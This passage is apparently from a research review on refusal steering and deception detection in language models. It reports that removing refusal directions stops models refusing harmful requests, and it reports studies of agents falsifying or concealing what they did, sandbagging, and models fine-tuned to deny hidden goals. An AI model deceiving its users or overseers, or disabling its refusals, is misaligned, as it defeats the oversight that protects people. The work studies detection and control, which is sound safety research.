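They suggest training specialised probes for different contexts and adding a gate that chooses between them. The quadratic score in the worked example can be written in just this form:

x + y − 2xy = (1 − y)x + y(1 − x)

When *y* is 0, the score is *x*, and when *y* is 1, it is 1 − *x*. The same formula can therefore be described as one nonlinear probe or as two linear probes with a gate. Either way, training requires examples from both contexts.

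## Which kind of unity matters for steering?

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs a component that controls that behaviour in every case they care about and leaves the model's other behaviour alone. A component that detects the concept well does not necessarily do this. Refusal is the best concept for studying the problem, because researchers have applied most of the tools described above to it, often in the same models.

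### From one direction to a cone

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used difference in means on harmful and harmless requests to find refusal directions. Adding the direction made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

Wollschläger and colleagues started from random directions instead. They adjusted each one until adding it produced refusals, removing it prevented them, and removing it barely changed the answers to harmless requests. They then looked for *concept cones*, which contain every mixture of a few orthogonal directions with no negative weights:

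r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is zero or more

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models it tested, and checks each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest directions had less effect in cones with more dimensions, and their effect fell faster in smaller Qwen models.

A cone doesn't have to mean several mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score 0.71x + 0.71y is above 3:

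| Intervention | Activation before | Activation after | Score after | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 along (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | 7.1 | Yes |
| Add 10 along (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 10) | 7.1 | Yes |
| Remove (1, 0) | (5, 5) | (0, 5) | 3.5 | Yes |
| Remove (0, 1) | (5, 5) | (5, 0) | 3.5 | Yes |
| Remove (0.71, 0.71) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

Adding a direction is a lenient test because any direction that raises the score will cause refusals if we add enough of it, so two orthogonal directions can look identical. Removing a direction is a stricter test, but its result depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 4, removing (1, 0), (0, 1) or any mixture of the two with no negative weights would stop the refusal. The example would then contain a two-dimensional cone, even though the model still computes only one score.

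Wollschläger and colleagues looked for better evidence of separate mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, they found that removing one of two orthogonal refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers, so orthogonal directions aren't necessarily independent. They then searched for directions that don't affect each other in this way and found several. Removing more of these together had a larger effect, which suggests that they contribute separately. However, the search aimed at the same target responses each time, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

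### How many directions does control require?

Someone steering a model usually cares more about how few directions are enough than about how many would work. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce and suppress it. Adding directions beyond that number should bring little improvement. The paper counts an incoherent response as a failure, even if the model stops refusing.

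In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and three extraction methods found directions that worked about equally well. But when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five directions didn't control refusal reliably.

This result shows that control over one kind of refusal doesn't guarantee control over another. It doesn't prove that general refusal needs more than five directions, because a different five might have worked. In Qwen, removing three or more directions also began to make the responses incoherent, which lowered the scores.

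### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues studied this variety most thoroughly. Seven of their 11 categories concern safety or content policy, including harmless requests that a model refuses by mistake. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or assume the model has a human body.

They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the categories' difference-in-means directions as typical in Gemma 2 9B. The median of their 55 values is 0.57, but only 18 fall within that range, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. They run from −0.06 to 0.92, and much of the variation follows the two groups:

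| Pairs of directions | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the safety and content-policy group | 21 | 0.71 |
| Both from the other group | 6 | 0.64 |
| One from each group | 28 | 0.42 |

Small samples can't explain the low values, because directions from independent samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Subject matter probably can't either, because Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subjects and every category covered many of them.

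The choice of benign prompts may matter more. Any peculiarity of the shared benign pool makes the ten directions that use it look more alike. The direction for mistaken refusals uses different benign prompts, and its cosine with the direction for incomplete requests is the lowest of any pair.

### Is the effect of every direction the same?

Joad and colleagues report that adding any of these directions has nearly the same effect, and they compare steering to turning a single control knob. They tested this on 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set.

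At the strengths used for the main results, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the benign ones. Because it refused nearly everything, differences between directions could hardly appear. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which had almost no effect and left the refusal rates at 50 and 47 per cent.

Their results for weaker steering in Gemma are more informative. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the model refused:

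| Direction added | Harmful, strength 30 | Benign, strength 30 | Harmful, strength 60 | Benign, strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92 | 38 | 94 | 47 |
| Requests that presuppose a body | 95 | 38 | 100 | 66 |
| Help with crimes | 98 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 98 | 82 | 100 | 100 |

At strength 30, refusals of benign prompts ranged from 38 to 82 per cent across the 11 directions. The near-identical effects in the main results are therefore partly a ceiling effect. Joad and colleagues call them the "high-strength limit" of curves that differ at moderate strengths.

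But the directions could still have the same effect and differ only in the strength needed to produce it. To check, we can compare them at strengths where the model refuses the same share of benign prompts. With the direction for requests that presuppose a body, the model refuses 66 per cent of benign prompts at strength 60, where it also refuses all the harmful ones. With the crime direction, it refuses 66 per cent of benign prompts at strength 30, where it also refuses 98 per cent of the harmful ones. This supports the view that the directions have the same effect, although harmful refusals are so close to 100 per cent that a real difference could be hard to see.

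The weak-steering data also have problems. At strength 10, Gemma refused only 20 to 29 per cent of benign prompts, less than the 50 per cent it was supposed to refuse without steering. For Llama 3 8B, the reported accuracies at low strengths don't match the reported refusal rates. Comparing directions at the same strength is probably more reliable than comparing them with the unsteered model.

### The same refusal for different reasons

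The directions do lead the model to give different reasons for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the direction for requests that presuppose a body, the model cited its own limitations in every refusal, whereas with the core safety direction it always cited safety. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was also the most common reason under the body direction.

They also rewrote the prompts used to find some directions, keeping the subject but changing the reason to refuse. After they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect.

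*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found something similar for refusals due to missing knowledge and those due to safety. Adding the direction for either type generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama models, and the stated reason for refusing tended to match the direction added.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split Gemma 2 9B's refusal direction into a component for harm and a component for refusals that refer to the model's own nature. Strengthening either component led the model to refuse only 14 to 16 per cent of ordinary questions, but those refusals matched the component's style. With the harm component strengthened, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish and described language learning as potentially dangerous.

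Removing the harm component clearly increased compliance on harmful prompts and had little effect on the other category. The effect of removing the other component was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for selective control is much stronger for the harm component.

Whether refusal counts as one thing under intervention therefore depends on which outcome we measure. One direction can often replace another if we only measure whether the model refuses. The directions aren't interchangeable if the model also has to give a sensible reason, since a user who asks an incomplete question should get a request for more detail rather than a warning about crime.

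### What removal shows

Removal separates the directions more clearly than adding does. Joad and colleagues removed each direction and measured the percentage of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety category | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Median of the 11 categories | 6.5 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Mixture of all categories, main results | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
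| Mixture of all categories, appendix average | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |

Most single-category directions had little effect beyond their own category, and some had almost none at all. We would expect this from the two-coordinate worked example if many refusals involve several directions at once.

The results for the safety direction conflict. Joad and colleagues write that removing it makes safety refusals collapse, and a separate test in their appendix supports this. Gemma's refusals fell to zero for crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, while 34 to 45 per cent remained for all four non-safety categories. But in the table above, removing the core safety direction changed only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals, even though most of those prompts also came from safety categories.

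The two tests probably used different safety directions. Another direction in the appendix, from the same safety dataset, changed 76 per cent of Gemma's refusals. If the tests did use different directions, "the safety direction" isn't specific enough to predict what removing it will do, because two reasonable estimates can have very different effects.

The mixed direction's broad effect also seems smaller than the main results suggest. The appendix gives averages of 35 to 46 per cent for directions that sample all 11 categories equally. The higher figures in the main results match those of other directions in the appendix, a different one for each model.

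In Gemma, the mixed direction still did much better than any single-category direction, the best of which changed 14 per cent of refusals. This is good evidence that the categories share a component. The evidence is weaker in the other two models, where the best single-category direction did better than the average mixture. In Qwen, the mixture's effect also ranged from 17 to 64 per cent depending on which prompts went into it.

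Even in Gemma, the mixture changed 57 per cent of safety and content-policy refusals but only 16 per cent of the others. Gemma's refusals seem to share a component without being fully unified.

### A shared core and a specialised tail

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each category, they ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma SAE by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on benign ones. They compared the top 1,000 features across categories and found a large shared core, plus a tail of features specific to one or a few categories. The tail included features that responded to harassment, predictions of the future or requests to transcribe audio.

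The reported size of the core can't be right. Joad and colleagues give it as 878 to 893 features common to all 11 lists, depending on the layer. Any feature on all 11 lists must also be on both lists in every pair, so the core can't be larger than the overlap between any two lists. But some pairs share only 787, 767 and 731 features at the three layers.

Even the corrected upper limits may be too high. An SAE activates few features on any one token, and this analysis used only one token per prompt. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active on refused prompts, features that were never active could fill the rest of each list. These inactive features would all tie at zero, and the ranking could put the same ones on every list. Counting only features with a clear difference in activity would avoid this.

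A feature in the core may also have more than one role. One shared feature seemed to represent requests for harmful public messages in the combined data, but requests for unsupported media in another dataset. The analysis used only one dictionary size, and in a larger SAE, feature splitting could move features from the core to the tail.

The steering results are more reliable evidence of shared control. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features for each category. Adding the result to the model's activations increased refusals much as the ordinary directions did, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. Using fewer than ten features gave unstable results. A concept can therefore have many features and still have one effective control.

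### Harmfulness and refusal

The SAE analysis examined the token just before the model's reply, by which point the model may have already combined different reasons for refusing into a common signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this position with the last token of the user's instruction in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

They looked at cases in which the model wrongly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled accepted harmless ones. The refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the earlier position mainly represents harmfulness and the later one mainly represents refusal.

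Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse them, with best rates of 94 and 100 per cent. Someone who measured only refusals might conclude that the two directions represent the same thing. Zhao and colleagues separated them by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers:

| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect on an ordinary reply | Effect on the question about harm |
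|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | More refusals | Answer tends to change from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More refusals | Answer usually stays "No" |

The harmfulness direction seems to change the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly changes how it responds. Part of this contrast could come from where the researchers intervened. They added the refusal direction to all the input tokens but the harmfulness direction only to those before the question, because adding the refusal direction to the earlier tokens alone had little effect.

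#### Kinds of harm

Harmfulness is less unified by direction than refusal is. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other risks, while the corresponding figure for refusal was 0.89. The refusal figure is compatible with the lower cosines that Joad and colleagues found, because all of these refusals concern harmful requests. Joad and colleagues also found cosines above 0.8 between the directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics.

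Zhao and colleagues then tested whether one harmfulness direction could change the model's judgement of another kind of harm. They used requests involving hate, harassment and violence, and subtracted harmfulness directions from different sources. The table shows how often the model then answered that a request would not cause harm:

| Source of the harmfulness direction | "No" answers |
|---|---|
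| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The averaged direction worked better than the mismatched one but only about half as well as the direction for the right category. If the category directions all had cosines of 0.6 with one another, their average would have a cosine of about 0.8 with each. A direction can therefore be quite similar to the right one and still have a much smaller effect. In the steering test with truth directions described above, specific directions also worked better than a general one.

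The adult-content result shows that what a steering direction controls needn't match the dataset's categories. But these figures come from one model and one kind of request, so they don't show how often a general harmfulness direction would fail.

#### What refusal responds to

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines which information a model uses when it refuses a request. The method copies part of an activation between two matched requests and measures how much the model's response changes. In Ai2's open model OLMo-3 7B, copying more of the model's moral information increasingly changed its moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could produce.

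Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement draws on much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusal seems to depend on broader moral information. Changing a model's decisions by changing its assessment of a request may therefore require steering a different component in each model.

### Separate features can still interfere

If harmfulness and refusal had separate SAE features, we might expect to be able to change one without changing the other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with simpler concepts in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

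The features looked well separated. Most were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and probes needed at least ten to predict it well. The researchers then steered with the feature that had the strongest estimated influence on each concept. They measured selectivity as

effect on the intended concept / total effect on unrelated concepts

With most SAEs, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33, so the combined side effects were three to four times as large as the intended effect. Each side effect could still be smaller than the intended one, because the total covers several other concepts and their values. Some features were much more selective, and the best score for most SAEs was between about 0.6 and 1.2.

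The effects of two features were also almost perfectly additive. Suppose one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, while another raises positive sentiment by 1 and past tense by 2. Together they raise both by 3. We can predict the combined effect, but each feature still changes both sentiment and tense. Mueller and colleagues conclude that features can act on separate parts of the activation and still affect the same concepts.

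The main experiments were a demanding test because they set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data. The researchers also measured the effects with probes on the model's final layer instead of in generated text. The amount of interference may differ with gentler steering or with safety concepts. But the experiments show that a feature can respond to one concept and influence several.

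### Control with few side effects

Directions that control refusal about equally well can also differ in their side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues measured how much removing a direction lowered a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Across seven models, the average drop was 5.6 points for the difference-in-means direction and 3.1 points for the direction they optimised. Their training procedure penalised changes to responses to harmless requests, which may explain the smaller drop.

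Other side effects can be hard to anticipate. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied models that should decline a question when an image doesn't contain enough information. Adding a refusal direction increased appropriate refusals in most conditions, but also caused generic refusals and made the models answer some questions they had previously declined. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 barely changed its accuracy at moral judgement, which fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

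Control can also fail because part of the behaviour depends on something outside the activation. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. The original reasoning partly counteracted steering when it was kept fixed. Steering was more effective when the model rewrote its reasoning while being steered. The written reasoning also influenced refusal without steering, so even the best direction at one layer may not control the behaviour completely.

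Measuring these effects is difficult because steering changes the form of a model's responses. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked the common method of identifying refusals by phrases such as "I cannot". The method caught only 57.5 per cent of the refusals that an independent judge identified, missing many that were worded differently. At high steering strengths, the model began repeating itself, which the method counted as not refusing. A direction could therefore appear to stop affecting refusal when it had made the output useless.

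The same paper reports that the geometry of an SAE feature helps predict how well it steers. Such measures could help researchers decide which features to test first, but neither they nor the number of features replaces testing the behaviour. The ten-feature refusal directions worked as a single control, while Mueller and colleagues found individual features with large side effects.

Someone steering a model therefore needs unity under intervention and few side effects. To establish both, they should test several candidate directions on every kind of case that matters, at strengths where differences between the directions can be seen. They should adjust the strengths until the directions have the same intended effect, then compare what else changes. For refusal, that would include the model's responses to benign requests, the reasons it gives, the coherence of its replies and its performance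 on unrelated tasks.

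## Which kind of unity matters for auditing?

Someone steering a model can try a direction, look at the result and adjust the direction. An auditor looking for deception rarely gets that feedback, because a case the detector misses looks just like an honest one. The auditor therefore needs unity by transfer, meaning that a detector built from known cases also works on other cases, including kinds of misconduct absent from its training data.

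For auditing, the most important kind of unity is whether a detector trained on some kinds of deception also works on others. If it doesn't, good results on known lies give little assurance that it will catch unknown ones. The other kinds of unity matter less. Deception could have forty SAE features, or directions with low cosine similarity to each other, and a single detector might still cover all of it. A component can also be useful for detecting deception without causing it.

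### How recall depends on the mix of cases

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of cases of each of four kinds of deception and 10 per cent of cases of a fifth. If all five kinds are equally common, its recall, the share of all deceptive cases that it catches, is (4 × 90 + 10) / 5 = 74 per cent. If the fifth kind makes up 80 per cent of cases, the same detector's recall is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 per cent.

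The mix does vary between models. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken tool. An AI judge checked what each model told the user against the record of what it had done. The judge classed misleading reports as falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out an important fact the model knew) or equivocation (evasive wording). The last column below applies a hypothetical detector that catches 90 per cent of falsifications and 10 per cent of concealments.

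| Model | Falsifications | Concealments | Recall of the imaginary detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 65 | 1 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 14 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 5 | 46% |

The DeepSeek sample is tiny, but in general, average recall over one model's cases may not hold for the next. Recall for each kind of deception is more informative, and the lowest figure matters most.

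### What splitting a concept costs

An auditor could instead use a separate detector for each kind. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest transcripts, independently of one another, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. For a million honest transcripts, that means about 49,000 are wrongly flagged, compared with 10,000 for a single detector. The number is lower if the detectors tend to flag the same honest transcripts.

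To bring the total false-alarm rate back to 1 per cent, each detector would have to run at about 0.2 per cent. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector that catches 90 per cent of its cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would catch only 77 per cent at 0.2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments show a cost of this sort. They trained one linear probe for each of their three types of deception and built a combined detector that fires when any of the probes does. Multiplying their reported rates by the number of cases gives the following counts:

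| Target false-alarm rate per neutral turn | Falsification probe, out of 37 falsifications | Combined detector, out of 39 deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 7 |
| 2% | 21 | 14 |
| 5% | 37 | 29 |

At the 2 per cent target, the combined detector caught a third fewer cases than the falsification probe alone. All but two of the 39 deceptions were falsifications, so the extra probes had almost nothing to detect, and the test doesn't establish how useful they would be on a more varied set.

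The false-alarm rates are also per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, probes with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate per turn would flag about 28 per cent of honest 16-turn runs. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by Gemini models. The results therefore show that a second model's activations can reveal deception, but not how the deceiving model represents it.

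### Matching probes to types of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that organisations should build detectors for the specific threats that worry them. They train linear probes on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive, with the same factual statement as the response to both. The probe learns to identify which prompt came before the response from the response's activations. The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true.

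They wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery. They also wrote control pairs and 34 more general wordings. To find out which choices matter, they trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompt pair, layer, training facts and tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

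| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intention to deceive more than the content of the statement. That fits the small effect of the training facts. The low figure for layers is less convincing, because the Gemma experiment compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, and a factor that varies little can't explain much variance. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a similar probe from layer 20 to layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B raised its AUROC on one kind of lie from 0.11 to 0.94.

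#### How much matching helps

Natarajan and colleagues then tested the Gemma probes at layer 20 on ten deception datasets:

| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt pair | Fixed in advance | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | Best on samples held back from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Probe matched to each dataset | Best on the dataset being tested | 0.797 |

The gains from matching varied widely. A prompt pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on questions where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. A concealment pair raised it from 0.518 to 0.657 on sandbagging. The generic probe already scored 0.984 on the convincing game, and matching added 0.001.

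The figure of 0.797 is an upper bound, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best probe. Some of the gain could be luck. If the AUROCs of 16 equally good probes varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would beat the average by about 0.05. But luck can't explain all of the gain, because the probe that ranked first on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. Picking the best probe still required labelled examples from that dataset, which an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception wouldn't have.

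A test on synthetic data avoids this problem by matching probes to types in advance. The researchers had a model generate honest and deceptive responses for each of the 16 types, then tested the probe of the same name on them. The matching probe beat the generic probe for 12 types and ranked in the top three for eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception helps, though not reliably. The test is also fairly easy, because both the training and the test examples involve instructions to deceive in a named way.

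Some of the 16 probes also gave similar scores. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average pairwise correlation of 0.85, so a single probe might do nearly as well as six for these types. The counterfeit probe, however, was distinct enough to form its own cluster.

Even the matched probes scored far below probes trained on the test datasets themselves, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. As in the results of Moustafa and colleagues described above, the activations contain the information, but training on other cases doesn't find it.

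### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Prompts that tell a model to lie are a convenient source of training data, but an auditor is usually looking for deception that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every scenario gave the model a fact and a user's question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit information. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and an AI judge labelled what it did.

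| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. This suggests a shared component, but cosine similarity is symmetric, so it could not have predicted that transfer would work better one way than the other.

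The asymmetry was much larger when probes were also used to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly classified 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, though they got nearly all honest responses right. Probes trained on spontaneous examples correctly classified 100 per cent of instructed fabrications and 92 per cent of instructed omissions. These results suggest that spontaneous examples are worth the extra effort of collecting them.

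Luikham also found that the token position that yields the best steering directions can be a poor one for detecting deception. Directions from the last token of the prompt were the most effective for steering, but a probe at that token, trained and tested on spontaneous deception, had an AUROC of only 0.604. The study covers a single model and scenarios written by AI, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

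A fixed threshold can turn a moderate loss of transfer into an almost complete one. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors separated prompted deception from truthful responses almost perfectly. But at the threshold in use, they flagged 9 per cent of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper notes that the missed lies were subtle, so some of the failure may be due to harder cases or doubtful labels.

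### Detectors built without examples of lies

Another way to avoid overfitting to one kind of lie is to build a detector without any examples of lies. Al Zami and colleagues built two such detectors for Llama 3.3 70B. Each is a direction computed as a difference in means at the model's middle layer.

To compute the *persona direction*, the researchers had the model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, then subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Eight of the deceptive characters came from earlier work, and they added four who deny knowing things they know.

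For the *knowledge direction*, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial of knowledge into the model's reply to every question. The denial is false for the first set and true for the second, so the difference between the sets should reflect whether the model knows the answer.

They tested both directions on Liars' Bench and on answers collected by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The AISI set contains 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from the same Llama model. The ordinary probe in the table was trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest and uses the same layer.

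| Detector | AUROC on AISI answers | Mean AUROC on five Liars' Bench datasets | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona direction | 0.977 | 0.899 | 47% |
| Knowledge direction | 0.899 | 0.825 | 21% |
| Sum of the two | 0.960 | 0.906 | 38% |
| Ordinary probe | 0.971 | 0.778 | 32% |

The persona direction transferred better than the ordinary probe across Liars' Bench but was no better on the AISI answers. Adding the new characters to the earlier ones raised the Liars' Bench average by 0.101. However, adding random characters to random sets often raised it by as much, so the improvement may not come from the new characters' deceptiveness.

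#### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Wording could also explain part of the persona direction's success. In the harm-pressure report dataset, most lies are false claims not to know something. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset, without any access to the model.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The persona direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. The knowledge direction scored 0.793, above that range. It also exceeded the random range clearly in Mistral Small 3.1 and narrowly in Qwen 2.5 72B, but not in Gemma 3 27B, where the test had only 34 lies.

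This is some evidence that the knowledge direction detects the model's knowledge, but the lies and honest denials were answers to different questions, and the direction may partly reflect that difference. Neither direction works reliably across models. The persona direction averaged 0.441 on Qwen's datasets, and the knowledge direction scored 0.236 on Gemma's AISI answers, where it usually ranked honest answers above lies.

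The results also show why an auditor can't rely on AUROC alone. On harm-pressure report, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary responses. The probe usually ranked the lies above the honest answers in the same dataset, but every lie scored below the threshold, which was set on other text.

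### Choosing components without target data

Auditors could also keep an ordinary probe and restrict it to the parts of the activation most likely to transfer. Yoo and Skapars improved their role-playing probe by limiting it to a few principal components. They also tested whether a probe's weights could identify which components to keep. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe worked about as well as using the full activation. Keeping those with the largest weights in a probe trained on sandbagging made transfer to sandbagging worse than chance.

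An auditor without labelled examples of the target deception would have to choose components by their descriptions, which helped only modestly on sandbagging. There is slight evidence of a common signal, though, because five components appeared in the best selections for more than one target, and the language model that rated the descriptions gave three of the five its highest score.

### Training one detector on many kinds

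Adding more kinds of deception to the training data seems to help a probe generalize. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests, a linear probe trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the other five. A probe trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth, and 0.915 when they excluded the harm-pressure report dataset.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took this approach much further. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, including deception games, lies under pressure and misreported tool results. Half contain a *knowing falsehood*, a statement the model believes is false. Almost all the training labels depend on evidence in the conversation or on common knowledge, so the researchers could use the same data for many models.

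One test involved agents that carried out a user's task and, in some runs, a hidden second task. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage scenarios. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out. But every training set sampled all 28 families equally, so this experiment shows the benefit of adding examples but doesn't test the benefit of adding families.

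#### Denials of a hidden goal

A harder test used eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so the text alone doesn't show whether it is a lie. The researchers trained a probe on each model's activations, using the same general dataset. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. That model's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, without that example, the model may not believe it has the goal.

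Another of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials to those customers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest denials. When the model denied the same goal to users of the free service, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the denials, so an audit that used only free accounts would have missed the goal. The model may not represent the goal as its own with those users.

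These results are strong evidence that one detector can catch many kinds of falsehood, including some it wasn't trained on. But Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude statements that are true but misleading, and deliberate omissions often involve only such statements. The results therefore don't show that their detector would catch this kind of deception.

### What a silent SAE feature shows

An auditor using an SAE can look up the features for a concept and check whether they are active on a transcript. If they are inactive, the auditor can't tell from that alone whether the concept is absent, the SAE has no feature for that kind of case, or a narrower feature is active instead because of absorption.

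*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 1,758 safety features from several layers of Qwen 2.5 3B. To find them, the researchers paired each query about a sensitive subject with a version that left the subject out, and looked for features that responded mainly to the original. A language model then described what activated each feature. The catalogue covers pornography, politics, violence and terror in some detail, but not deception, so all 1,758 features could be inactive while the model was lying.

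Even within those subjects, the number of features depends heavily on the sparsity budget. These are the counts for the MLP output at layer 17, from SAEs of the same size:

| Features that may be active at once | Safety features found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, so finding no safety features with a budget of 2,000 can't mean the model has no safety concepts.

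Two of Weng and colleagues' examples show that features can be inactive for different reasons. They asked the model what 20 adult websites were for and found three features that closely tracked its answers. For OnlyFans, these features were barely active even though the model confidently identified the site as adult, so the information must have been somewhere else in the activations. In the other example, features for child sexual exploitation were weak or absent when a malicious request was in Hindi, and the model failed to refuse it. Here the weak or absent features seem to reflect a real gap in the model's understanding.

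An auditor needs evidence from outside the SAE to tell these situations apart. If a probe on the original activations detects the concept, or the model's behaviour depends on it, the SAE has missed something. If neither is true, the concept is more likely to be absent, but the probe may have missed it too.

### How Anthropic has used features in audits

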